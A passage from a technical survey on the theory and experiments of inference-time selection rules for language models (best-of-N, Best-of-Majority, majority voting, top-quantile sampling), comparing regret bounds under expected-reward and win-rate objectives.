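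The theory sets α at 3/(4C*), three quarters of the best response's probability. A developer rarely knows this probability and so has to guess it. If α is too high, the filter removes the best response, and no later step can recover it.

In the running example, C* is 20 and the threshold is 0.0375. A and D both have probability 0.05, so with unlimited samples both pass it. With k = 1 the rule returns D, for a regret of 0.80, and with k = 2 it submits D and A, for a regret of zero. Raising α to 0.1 removes both, because counting cannot separate an excellent response from a bad one that is equally rare. The rule then returns B, and its regret is 0.30 whether it submits one response or two.

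### Proving the bound

Suppose for now that the filter works as intended, so that y* survives and every survivor has probability at least 1/(4C*). If the rule submits y*, the regret is zero. Otherwise it submits k responses that all score at least as high as y*, so the score gap in the three-term identity is never positive. The regret from the i-th submission alone is then at most ε_opt + Δ_i, where Δ_i is the absolute error on that submission. Only the best submission counts, so

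regret ≤ ε_opt + min_i Δ_i

The smallest of k numbers is at most their root mean square. Since each submission has probability at least 1/(4C*), multiplying its squared error by 4C*·π_ref(ŷ_i) can only increase it. This gives

min_i Δ_i ≤ √((1/k)·Σ_i Δ_i²) ≤ √((4C*/k)·Σ_i π_ref(ŷ_i)·Δ_i²) ≤ √(4C*·ε_RM²/k)

The last step holds because the terms in this sum are among those in the sum that defines ε_RM². This requires the k submissions to be distinct, since otherwise the sum could include one large error k times.

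The filter uses sample frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may drop y* or keep a response whose probability is below 1/(4C*). A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count is likely to stray from its expected value, shows that dropping y* is unlikely once N is large.

The second mistake is harder to rule out because there may be infinitely many rare responses, and adding up a small probability for each could give a useless total. Di and colleagues therefore pack the rare responses into at most 4C* groups, each with total probability at most 1/(2C*). If one response in a group reaches the threshold of 3/(4C*), so does the group as a whole, and it is enough to bound the chance of this for each group. Altogether,

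regret ≤ ε_opt + √(4C*·ε_RM²/k) + 5C*·e^(−N/(32C*))

The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to C*, but the constants are large. With C* = 100, getting the last term down to 0.01 takes about 34,600 samples. Some of this is slack in the proof, but the filter also needs many samples to distinguish a response with probability 0.01 from the threshold of 0.0075. A normal approximation suggests that keeping the best response 99% of the time takes about 8,600 samples.

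### Why the error on the best response remains

Take C* = 100 and ε_RM = 0.02, and suppose that N is large enough to ignore the last term.

| k | √(C*·ε_RM²/k) | The same term with the proof's constant | Largest possible ε_opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last column applies the earlier limit on the error of a response with probability 1/C* to the best response:

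ε_opt ≤ √(C*·ε_RM²)

With one submission, ε_opt is therefore never larger than the other term, and omitting ε_opt changes the bound by at most a constant factor. This is why Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-N, which covers k = 1, has no separate ε_opt term. At k = 16, the other term is a quarter of its size at k = 1, while ε_opt can still be 0.20 and make up most of the bound.

Submitting more responses helps with overrated responses because the mean squared error limits how many responses the reward model can overrate by a given amount. All k slots are wasted only if the model overrates k different responses, each common enough to pass the filter. If each has the minimum probability of 0.0025, a mean squared error of 0.0004 allows an overestimate of 0.40 on one response but only 0.10 on each of 16.

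A single underestimate of the best response can still cause regret. Suppose the best response has probability 0.01, a true reward of 1 and a score of 0.80, while sixteen others have true rewards and scores of 0.81. The reward model makes no other errors, so ε_RM is 0.02. All sixteen outscore the best response, so submitting them gives a regret of 0.19 even though none of their scores is inflated. Submitting a seventeenth response would remove the regret here, but not if there were more responses like these sixteen.

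For very large k, the bound is loose. At most 1/α responses can each make up at least a share α of the samples. With the theoretical threshold, this limit is 4C*/3, or 133 in this example. Once k reaches it, the rule submits every survivor, so neither the reward model nor ε_opt affects the result.

### The lower bound and what it covers

Di and colleagues prove that no selection rule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If C* ≥ 2k, then for any rule there is a problem on which

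regret ≥ c·(ε_opt + √(C*·ε_RM²/k))

for some constant c that doesn't depend on the problem.

The proof uses two constructions. Each has 2k responses with the same probability, 1/C*, and the same score, so the rule cannot distinguish between them. Only one of these responses is the best, and the rule can submit only k, so it misses the best one at least half the time, averaged over which of the 2k responses is best.

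For the term with k, the reward model gives all 2k responses a score of 1, but only one has a true reward of 1. The other 2k − 1 split the permitted squared error equally, so each has a true reward of 1 − √(C*·ε_RM²/(2k − 1)). With C* = 100 and ε_RM = 0.02, the average regret is at least 0.038 for k = 4 and at least 0.018 for k = 16, about a fifth of the corresponding upper bounds.

For the ε_opt term, all 2k responses score 1 − ε_opt. This score equals the true reward of every response except the best, whose true reward is 1. Missing the best response gives a regret of ε_opt, so the average regret is at least ε_opt/2 for any k up to C*/2.

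This lower bound, like Huang and colleagues', is for the worst case, so a large ε_opt may not increase the regret for a particular reward model. For example, if a model scores every response exactly 0.1 too low, ε_opt is 0.1, but the shift cancels in the regret, and Best-of-Majority submits the best response whenever that response passes the filter. Because ε_opt is an absolute value, it also counts scoring the best response too high as an error, even though this can only help selection.

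Error on the best response is harmful when the reward model underestimates that response relative to its rivals, as in the example with sixteen responses at 0.81. A developer who measures a large ε_opt should therefore check whether the good-but-not-best responses have similar errors. If they do, the developer can infer little about regret from ε_opt. Di and colleagues leave lower bounds for individual problems, rather than the worst case, to future work.

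### Where majority voting fails

Majority voting, or self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer, or the k most frequent, without using the reward model. Weighted majority voting multiplies each answer's frequency by an increasing function w of its score.

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and probability 0.10, a second answer has a true reward of 0.5 and probability 0.40, and the remaining half of the samples have reward 0. Let the reward model be perfect and let w(r) = r. With many samples, the best answer's weighted vote is 0.10 and the second answer's is 0.20, so the rule returns the second answer. Best-of-N would return the best answer if it appeared even once among the samples.

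Di and colleagues extend this example to k submissions by adding enough mediocre answers to fill all k. They show that even with a perfect reward model, the regret can be at least 1/4 for any N of at least 9C*·log(2k + 2). A steeper function w does not prevent this, since the same construction works with a rarer best answer.

The construction needs an answer with partial credit. If answers are simply right or wrong, the reward model is perfect and w(0) = 0, weighted voting always returns a correct answer when it has sampled one. Plain majority voting can still fail on such tasks, because it never looks at the scores. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves how quickly this happens. If the correct answer has probability p and some wrong answer has a higher probability q, the chance that majority voting returns the correct answer is at most

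e^(−N(√q − √p)²)

If the correct answer has probability p = 0.30 and a wrong answer has probability q = 0.40, the chance that majority voting returns the correct answer is below 3% at N = 500 and below 0.1% at N = 1,000. If the correct answer is the most probable one, the chance of error falls exponentially with N instead. More samples make majority voting more consistent, but whether this helps or hurts accuracy depends on which answer the reference model makes most probable.

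*Majority of the Bests* (2025) also combines counts and scores. It repeatedly draws subsets from the samples, finds the best-of-N winner in each, and returns the answer that wins most often. In the running example, best-of-4 returns B 56.5% of the time, so always returning B, its most likely winner, would reduce the regret from 0.373 to 0.30. *Majority of the Bests* reports higher accuracy than best-of-N, majority voting and a weighted version of best-of-N in most of its 30 experimental setups. Like Best-of-Majority, the method needs discrete final answers that it can count.

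### Best-of-N with several submissions

Best-of-N can fail with k submissions for either of two familiar reasons. If N is at most C*, the samples may well not include the best response, and the regret can be at least 1/4 even with a perfect reward model. If N is larger, Di and colleagues construct a problem with regret of at least a constant times

min{1, √(N·ε_RM²/k)}

Their construction contains 2k traps, each with probability 2/N and a score just above the best response's. Each trap's true reward is lower than the best response's by ¼·√(N·ε_RM²/k). Each trap has about an 86% chance of appearing among the N samples, so usually at least k of them appear and fill all k submission slots. With C* = 100, ε_RM = 0.02, k = 4 and N = 10,000, each trap is worse than the best response by 0.25. Best-of-Majority would nearly always discard these traps, since their probability of 0.0002 is far below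 its threshold.

This also means that best-of-N is not scaling-monotonic, as Di and colleagues define the term. For fixed k and C*, a rule is scaling-monotonic if its regret is guaranteed to be as small as desired whenever N is large enough and the reward model is accurate enough, where the required accuracy doesn't depend on N. Best-of-N doesn't meet this definition because, for any positive ε_RM, damaging traps are possible once N is large enough. Best-of-Majority does, because its bound doesn't grow with N and ε_opt goes to zero along with ε_RM.

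Di and colleagues leave open whether best-of-N with a well-chosen N can also achieve regret that shrinks like 1/√k. Huang and colleagues' analysis for k = 1 doesn't produce this factor, and Di and colleagues conjecture that such a bound may be impossible. But two steps from the existing proofs are enough to give one, up to a logarithm. If the samples include y* and best-of-N doesn't submit it, the k submissions all score at least as high, so the regret is again at most ε_opt plus the root mean square of their errors. The sum of their squared errors is at most the sum over all distinct sampled responses. A response y appears among the samples with probability at most N·π_ref(y), so that sum is at most N·ε_RM² on average. Therefore

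regret ≤ ε_opt + √(N·ε_RM²/k) + (1 − 1/C*)^N

where the last term is the chance of never sampling y*. Setting N to C* times a logarithm makes the last term small and leaves ε_opt plus √(C*·ε_RM²/k), times the square root of that logarithm.

With C* = 100 and ε_RM = 0.02, the part of this bound other than ε_opt is about 0.22 for k = 4 with 350 samples, and about 0.12 for k = 16 with 450 samples. For Best-of-Majority it is 0.21 and 0.11, but the proof requires about 34,600 samples. Best-of-N needs the best response to appear only once among the samples, while the filter needs it to appear often enough to estimate its frequency. The main theoretical advantage of Best-of-Majority is therefore that its bound stays useful when N is too large. At 34,600 samples and k = 4, the bound for best-of-N exceeds 1 and is useless.

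### Experiments on mathematics problems

Di and colleagues tested the rules with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the reference model and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model specialised in mathematics. They drew 2,000 solutions per question for GSM8K and 500 per question for MATH-500 and AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. They grouped solutions with mathematically equivalent final answers and gave each answer the average score of its solutions.

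Their version of best-of-N is a little unusual because it ranks each answer by the average score of its solutions, not by its highest-scoring solution. One lucky score for a common answer therefore has little effect. An answer that appears only once still depends entirely on that one solution's score, so rare answers probably produce most of the inflated averages. With N = 500 and α = 0.005, an answer must appear at least three times to be kept.

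The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one correct submission, using α = 0.005 for Best-of-Majority:

| Benchmark | Rule | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | 83.6 | 88.6 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| GSM8K | Majority voting | 82.7 | 90.0 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-Majority | 85.3 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| MATH-500 | Best-of-N | 83.6 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
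| MATH-500 | Majority voting | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| MATH-500 | Best-of-Majority | 86.8 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| AIME24 | Best-of-N | 53.3 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| AIME24 | Majority voting | 36.7 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| AIME24 | Best-of-Majority | 53.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Best-of-Majority's gains over best-of-N are mostly at small k. On MATH-500 with one submission, it solves 16 more questions than best-of-N but two more than majority voting. At k = 10, it solves one more than either. On GSM8K and AIME24, best-of-N beats Best-of-Majority at k = 10, and majority voting also beats it on GSM8K from k = 5.

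Many of these differences amount to only a few questions. One AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 6.7-point leads at k = 2 and k = 3 are two problems each. The GSM8K percentages are all consistent with a test set of 341 questions, in which case the 1.8-point lead at k = 1 is six questions.

The filter probably causes the reversal at large k. Best-of-Majority submits fewer than k answers when fewer survive the filter, and it may have discarded a correct but rare answer. With α = 0.015 on AIME24, accuracy rises from 50% at k = 1 to 60% at k = 2 and stays there through k = 10. A simple remedy would be to fill the empty slots with the highest-scoring discarded answers, which could never lower the result because only the best submission counts.

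When only one submission was allowed (k = 1), making the filter stricter by raising α from 0.003 to 0.015 increased accuracy from 85.3% to 86.2% on GSM8K and from 86.0% to 87.4% on MATH-500. The same change reduced accuracy on AIME24 from 56.7% to 50.0%, perhaps because correct answers to harder problems are rarer. These comparisons use the test questions, so a developer should tune α on other questions of similar difficulty.

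Di and colleagues also varied N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24, with k set to 1, 3 and 5. Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady and outperformed it from N = 200 onwards. This agrees with the theory, although the fixed N in the main comparison disadvantages best-of-N, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

With a smaller reference model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Best-of-Majority matched best-of-N on GSM8K and beat it on MATH-500 and AIME24. It beat majority voting on GSM8K and MATH-500 for k up to 5. Replacing the reward model with InternLM2-reward, which is weaker at mathematics, did not change the overall conclusions.

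### Submissions that fail together

Best-of-Majority picks the k highest-scoring responses without considering how similar they are. This makes sense when the responses are distinct final answers to a question with one correct answer. At most one of them can be right, so the chance of success is the sum of their individual chances, and the best choice is the k answers most likely to be correct.

Submitting the responses with the highest individual chances of being correct is less sensible when several can be right or wrong for the same reason. Suppose two responses use the same method, which has a 60% chance of working, and both are correct if it works and wrong if it doesn't. Submitting both gives only a 60% chance that at least one is correct. Replacing one with an independent response that has a 40% chance of being correct raises this to 76%.

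Salmani, Javanmard and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Pass@k Optimization for Thought Pruning*, address this problem for partial solutions. Their procedure generates the beginnings of N solutions, keeps k and runs only those to the end. They model the outcome of solution i with a hidden score

Z_i = q_i + h_i·f + m_i

and count the solution as correct if Z_i is positive. Here q_i is the solution's predicted quality, h_i is a vector that summarises the language model's internal state, f is a random vector shared by all the solutions, and m_i is independent noise. Solutions with similar vectors h_i tend to have high or low scores together.

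The procedure then searches for the k solutions that are least likely to all fail. This probability has no simple formula, so Salmani and colleagues use an approximation. Even minimising the approximation exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known for it in general. They therefore add one solution at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the estimated chance of success. The resulting set has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest estimated chance possible with k solutions. This guarantee applies only to the approximation, so the chosen solutions may still be poor if the model of quality or similarity is poor.

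On eight open-weight reasoning models, their method did better than keeping the highest-scoring solutions or the most varied ones, with the largest gains at moderate k. It measures similarity without requiring identical answers, so it could in principle apply to free text. The experiments, however, used tasks with checkable answers, where it is clear whether at least one submission succeeded.

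## Judging the reward model by rankings and the result by win rate

The guarantees so far use mean squared error to judge the reward model and expected true reward to judge the outcome. In a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block argue that neither measure suits best-of-N. They judge the reward model by how often it ranks two responses wrongly, and the outcome by how often the returned response beats an ordinary one. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

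### The case against squared error and expected reward

Sriraman and Block object that rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not the selection. A partial answer is that no increasing transformation of the scores affects the selection, so the guarantee for best-of-N holds with the smallest squared error that any such transformation can achieve.

The objection about training is harder to answer. Reward models learn from comparisons, which provide little information about the size of large differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose reward is 10 higher wins 99.995% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 12 higher wins 99.9994%. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of comparisons. Sriraman and Block note that the number of comparisons needed to learn the rewards themselves can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

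The scale of the scores can also depend on how the developer collected the comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses training pairs whose preferred response is the best of N samples. If the rejected response is an independent sample, the target scores keep the true order, but their values depend on N. If both responses come from the same N candidates, as is common in practice, Bradley–Terry scores generally can't fit the preferences exactly, but as N grows, the best fit approaches the same targets.

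Expected reward has a similar problem, since a numerical true reward may not exist if people supply only comparisons. A win rate needs only the probability that people prefer one response to another. Schweisthal and colleagues point out that the win rate is therefore well defined even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong.

### Pairwise error

For a scoring function r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if r(y) is higher than r(y′), 0 if it is lower and ½ if they tie. The pairwise error is the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward over two independent draws from the reference model:

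ε_pw = E|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|

In the running example, the true order is A, B, C, D and the reward model's order is D, A, B, C. They disagree only when exactly one of the two draws is D, so ε_pw = 2·0.05·0.95 = 0.095.

A small pairwise error ε_pw doesn't guarantee a small squared error, and a small squared error doesn't guarantee a small ε_pw. Doubling every score leaves ε_pw unchanged but can make the squared error large. The reverse can happen because ε_pw counts swapping two nearly equal responses as heavily as swapping an excellent one and a terrible one. If 80% of responses have almost the same true reward, tiny random errors can scramble their order. Sriraman and Block construct such a case, in which ε_pw stays above 0.16 while the squared error shrinks to zero.

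Ranking accuracy is the right criterion for judging a reward model used for selection, but not necessarily one used for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-N at any N. It also shows that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

### Win-rate regret

Let W*(π) be the probability that a response from policy π has a higher true reward than an independent response from the reference model, with ties counting one half. The win-rate regret is W*(π*) − W*(π̂).

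A policy's win rate is also the average percentile of its responses among the reference model's responses, ranked by true reward. In the running example, A wins 97.5% of the time, B 77.5%, C 32.5% and D 2.5%. The reference model wins 50% against itself. Best-of-4 wins 62.6%, so its win-rate regret against always returning A is 0.349. N = 4 is again the best choice, and from N = 12 best-of-N loses to a single random sample more often than it wins.

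The win rate must be computed with the true reward, or something close to it. If it is computed with the same reward model used for selection and ties are rare, best-of-N wins N/(N + 1) of the comparisons however inaccurate the scores are. *Privacy Without Regret* uses this to show that a high win rate under the reward model can occur alongside a large regret.

### The E_M divergence

Sriraman and Block also replace the coverage coefficient. For a number M, the E_M divergence is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's:

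E_M(π*) = Σ_y max{π*(y) − M·π_ref(y), 0}

The policy that returns A and B half the time each gives A probability 0.5. With M = 5, the limit on A is 5·0.05 = 0.25, so the policy exceeds it by 0.25. B is well within its limit, so E_5 = 0.25. With M = 10, the limit on A rises to 0.5, so neither probability is above its limit and E_10 = 0.

The divergence equals the total variation distance from π* to the closest policy within the limit. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of responses. The divergence suits best-of-N because matching a policy to within E_M takes at least about M samples.

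Unlike the uniform coverage coefficient, E_M isn't sensitive to a single extreme ratio. The one-in-a-million response from the earlier examples, to which π* assigns probability 0.001, adds at most 0.001 to E_M. E_M is also at most C*/M, a bound that Huang and colleagues use in their proofs.

### Bounding the win-rate regret in three parts

Write Ŵ for the win rate when the reward model is the judge, and π*_M for the closest policy to π* that respects the limit M. The regret splits into

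W*(π*) − W*(π̂) = [W*(π*) − Ŵ(π*_M)] + [Ŵ(π*_M) − Ŵ(π̂)] + [Ŵ(π̂) − W*(π̂)]

This is the three-term identity again, with win rates instead of rewards and a truncated comparison policy. For the running example, let π* always return A and let M be 20, so that the truncation changes nothing:

| N | Win rate judged by r̂ | Win rate judged by r* | Underestimate of A | Gap | Error on the chosen response | Regret |
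|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.762 | 0.626 | 0.050 | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.349 |
| 16 | 0.916 | 0.406 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.510 | 0.569 |

The proof bounds each bracket separately:

1. Replacing π* with π*_M costs at most E_M(π*), because a win rate lies between 0 and 1. Changing the judge from r* to r̂ costs at most M·ε_pw, because π*_M makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference model does.
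2. The imitator from the earlier proofs approximates π*_M with an error of at most ½·e^(−N/M), and under r̂ best-of-N does at least as well as the imitator.
3. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so changing the judge back costs at most N·ε_pw.

Adding these up gives

regret ≤ E_M(π*) + (M + N)·ε_pw + ½·e^(−N/M)

for any M. Setting M = N/log(1/ε_pw) leaves about N·ε_pw for reward errors plus E_M(π*) for search. The published theorem multiplies the first term by another logarithm, but the proof doesn't need it.

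If the comparison policy needs M = 20 and the reward model misorders one pair in 10,000, the bound limits the loss to 1.5 percentage points of win rate with about 110 samples. With the running example's ε_pw of 0.095, the bound is almost uninformative. At N = 4, it allows the third bracket alone to be as large as 0.38, while the actual value is 0.135.

Chat benchmarks often compare responses with those of a fixed strong model instead of the reference model. Sriraman and Block extend the bound to this case by assuming that no response is more than L times as likely under the strong model as under the reference model. The reward-error term then grows by a factor of L, which could be enormous if the strong model is much better than the reference model. When discussing earlier guarantees, Sriraman and Block doubt that a uniform limit on probability ratios is realistic for long responses.

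### Why no rule does much better

Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound. They assume that no single response has positive probability, a reasonable idealisation for long texts. For any selection rule and any ε below one half, there are then a true reward, a reward model with ε_pw ≤ ε and a comparison policy for which

regret ≥ (1/6)·min_M {M·ε + E_M(π*)}

The upper bound for best-of-N contains the same two terms, so a well-chosen N achieves this up to a logarithmic factor.

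In the proof, the reward model gives every response the same score. For any selection rule, the responses it makes at most twice as likely account for at least half of the reference model's probability. All the good responses are chosen from this group. If they make up 1% of the reference model's responses, the rule returns one at most 2% of the time, while a comparison policy that makes them 20 times as likely returns one 20% of the time. The win-rate regret is half of this difference, so it is at least 0.09.

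The number of samples is also close to optimal. If the reward model is perfect and only the top 1/M of responses are good, every selection rule has probability (1 − 1/M)^N of finding no good response among its N samples. Each such miss lowers the win rate by 0.5. With M = 20, keeping the regret below 0.01 takes at least 77 samples.

### Why this doesn't contradict the earlier result

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is suboptimal for expected reward under average coverage, for any N. This result and the win-rate result are both correct because they concern different losses. The examples where best-of-N does badly on expected reward rely on rare responses, which barely affect the win rate.

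In their trap construction with C* = 100, N = 500 and ε_RM = 0.02, an ordinary response has probability 0.989 and a true reward of 0. The best response has probability 0.01 and a true reward of 1. The trap has probability 0.001, the highest reward-model score and a true reward of 0.55. Best-of-500 samples the trap 39% of the time and then always returns it, so the expected-reward regret is about 0.18. But the trap is still much better than an ordinary response and wins 98.95% of comparisons, compared with 99.5% for the best response, so the win-rate regret is only about 0.004.

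The rates also differ. For expected reward, best-of-N has a slower rate than the general lower bound, even with the best N. For win rate, the bound has an error term, N·ε_pw, and a search term of about C*/N. Choosing N to balance the two gives about √(C*·ε_pw), apart from logarithms, and the lower bound has the same form.

For right-or-wrong tasks, the two objectives agree. If the reference model is correct with probability p, a policy that is correct with probability s has a win rate of ½(1 − p) + ½s, so the win-rate regret is exactly half the expected-reward regret.

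Best-of-N is still unsafe at large N. Overoptimisation lowers the win rate too, because a trap that is truly worse than ordinary responses loses most comparisons, as D does in the running example.

### Small pairwise error with a large loss of reward

A small pairwise error guarantees little about expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove this with a reward model that gives the same top score to a fraction 1/M of the responses. Within this group, responses with a small total probability ε under the reference model are worthless, and the rest are valuable. They place the worthless responses where the selection rule is most likely to choose, so when the rule picks from the group, it returns a worthless response with probability at least ε·M.

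With M = 10 and ε = 0.001, this fraction is 1% and the pairwise error is below 0.001. The regret is at least 0.01 if a valuable response is worth 1, and at least 10 if it is worth 1,000. The theorem therefore requires rewards with no upper limit.

Best-of-N can also lose most of the reward when rewards lie between 0 and 1, if valuable responses are rare enough. Suppose 99.9% of responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other 0.1% have a reward of 1. The reward model ranks responses correctly except that it places those with reward 1 just below the top 1% of its ranking. The pairwise error is then 2·0.001·0.01 = 0.00002. Best-of-1,000 almost always samples at least one response from that top 1%, so it returns a response with a true reward of at most 0.1. Compared with always returning a response with reward 1, the expected-reward regret is at least 0.9, but the win-rate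 regret is about 0.0015.

The squared error is more informative here. Although it is only about 0.0008, multiplying it by the coverage coefficient of 1,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.9.

### Choosing at random from the top scores

Best-of-N needs a well-chosen N for win rate as well. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a rule whose guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
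2. Keep the N/M highest-scoring responses, rounding N/M up.
3. Return one of these at random, each with equal probability.

With M = 10 and N = 1,000, the rule picks from the top 100 responses. If N is at most M, the rule keeps only one response, so it is the same as best-of-N.

The rule approximates the policy that maximises the average score minus R_max·E_M. Moving probability above the limit M costs R_max per unit, and no gain in score can exceed that. The best policy therefore stays within the limit and gives the highest-scoring responses M times their usual probability until it has no probability left to assign. This means sampling from the top 1/M of the reference model's responses. The guarantee is

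regret ≲ E_M(π*) + M·ε_pw + 1/N

The reward-error term contains M instead of N. Each of the N samples is returned with probability at most M/N, so selection makes no response more than M times as likely, however large N is. Increasing N only makes the cutoff more precise.

The 1/N term holds only if tied scores are rare, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. Suppose a scorer only passes or fails responses and passes a fraction 1/M of them. Many batches will contain fewer than N/M passes, and the rule will sometimes return a failing response. Even if the scorer is always right, this lowers the win rate by roughly 0.2·√(M/N). The loss still disappears as N grows, but more slowly, at the √(M/N) rate that Sriraman and Block prove for comparisons with other models.

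In the running example, the rule does better than the earlier ones. The table gives each rule at its best setting, with unlimited samples for the last two:

| Rule | Setting | Expected-reward regret | Win-rate regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 0.373 | 0.349 |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β ≈ 0.11 | 0.357 | 0.314 |
| Top-quantile | M ≈ 2.2 | 0.322 | 0.261 |

With this M, the rule samples from the top 45% of responses, which are D, A and B. It returns D 11% of the time and never returns C. D's inflated score gets it into the group but gives it no further advantage. The choice of M still matters, because with M = 20 the rule always returns D.

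Sriraman and Block report no experiments. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer can tune N, since their rule performs similarly and has its own setting to tune. InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee for expected reward also doesn't carry over to their rule. Adapting the best-of-N proof to the rule gives error terms of about R_max·C*/M and √(M·ε_RM²), which lead to the same slow rate as before.

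### When the chi-squared penalty does much worse

InferenceTimePessimism weights responses by how far their scores exceed a threshold, so one exaggerated score can attract a lot of probability. Sriraman and Block show that its win-rate regret can be larger than the top-quantile rule's by any factor, even with the best β. Their construction has three responses, shown here with one choice of numbers:

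| Response | Probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best | 0.099 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spurious | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |

The pairwise error is only 0.002. With M = 10, the top-quantile rule samples from the best and spurious responses in proportion to their usual probabilities. It returns the spurious one 1% of the time, for a win-rate regret of 0.0095. InferenceTimePessimism does best with a threshold of zero, which makes its weights proportional to the scores. The spurious response then gets ten times the weight of the best one, and the rule returns it 9.2% of the time, for a regret of 0.087.

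Much of this gap comes from the scale of the scores. If the developer converts them to percentiles first, the best response scores about 0.95 and the spurious one about 1. InferenceTimePessimism can then return the spurious response only 1.1% of the time. The conversion would be a mistake if the large score were accurate, because it would discard evidence that one response is far more valuable than the others.

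### Choosing the objective

For tasks with right or wrong answers, the choice hardly matters. Expected reward is the more convenient measure because it is simply accuracy.

Win rate is usually better for chat, where the evidence is people's preferences and a reward of 0.7 has no clear meaning. But it doesn't measure the size of the differences. A rule that wins 60% of comparisons might be slightly better on most prompts and much worse on the rest, so a sample of the losses is worth reading.

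Sometimes preferences don't produce a ranking, because people may prefer one response to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) handles this by estimating the preference between every pair of sampled responses and computing a minimax solution, a random mixture that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. The remaining gap from an ideal solution is at most a constant times the preference model's error times a measure of uniform coverage.

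Expected reward is a better objective than win rate when a few outputs are worth far more than the rest, as when a model proposes drug candidates or ideas for a proof. A breakthrough and a good idea can both beat 99% of ordinary responses, so win rate against those responses doesn't distinguish them. In such cases the developer needs a reward model that estimates how valuable the top responses are, which may require measured outcomes as well as comparisons.

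Win rate also gives little weight to rare but very harmful outputs. If a rule returns dangerous instructions once in a thousand responses, eliminating them raises its win rate by at most 0.001. Expected reward can account for the harm if the developer penalizes it heavily enough, but the penalty widens the range of rewards and loosens any guarantee that depends on R_max.

A separate safety limit is often more practical, although a learned safety model makes errors too. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses selection among the responses that such a model accepts. Some of these will be unsafe, and choosing the highest reward score can make returning them more likely. The paper's remedy is to limit how much selection can raise any response's probability among the accepted responses.

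## Working out how accurate the reward model must be

The guarantees so far bound the regret for a reward model of a given accuracy. Solving them for accuracy instead shows how accurate the model must be to guarantee a target regret. The required accuracy is much higher than published reward models are known to reach, yet best-of-N often works well with those models.

### Accuracy needed for a regret of 0.1

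Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the target regret is 0.1 and the coverage coefficient is 100. The bound for InferenceTimePessimism is about √(C*·ε_RM²), so ε_RM must be at most about 0.01. The bound for best-of-N under average coverage is about (C*·ε_RM²)^(1/3), so ε_RM must be at most about 0.003. The table shows the same calculation for the other guarantees from Huang and colleagues, Di and colleagues, and Sriraman and Block, ignoring constants and logarithms.

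| Rule and objective | Accuracy needed | Samples | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism, expected reward | ε_RM = 0.01 | 1,000 | C* = 100, well-chosen β |
| Best-of-N, expected reward | ε_RM = 0.003 | 1,000 | C* = 100, well-chosen N |
| Best-of-N, expected reward | ε_RM = 0.01 | 100 | C_∞ = 100, well-chosen N |
| Best-of-Majority, four submissions | ε_RM = 0.02 and ε_opt below 0.1 | 100 | One best response with probability 0.01, answers that recur |
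| Best-of-N, win rate | ε_pw = 0.001 | 100 | C_∞ = 100, well-chosen N |
| Best-of-N, win rate | ε_pw = 0.0001 | 1,000 | C* = 100, well-chosen N |

The requirement of 0.003 matters when C_∞ is far larger than C*. When best-of-N is compared with a single best response, C_∞ and C* are equal, so the reward model only needs to be accurate to within 0.01.

Four submissions double the permitted ε_RM, provided that ε_opt also stays below 0.1.

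Under average coverage, halving the target regret requires dividing the reward-estimation error ε_RM by about 2.8 for best-of-N, but only by 2 for InferenceTimePessimism.

The required accuracy also depends on the constants in the bounds. With unlimited samples, the explicit bound for the policy behind InferenceTimePessimism guarantees a regret of at most 0.1 if ε_RM is at most 0.005. The lower bound shows that no selection rule can guarantee this once ε_RM exceeds 0.04, so the largest error that still allows the guarantee is between 0.005 and 0.04. For win rate under uniform coverage, the explicit bound requires a pairwise error of about 0.0002 and about 330 samples.

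### How accurate reward models are

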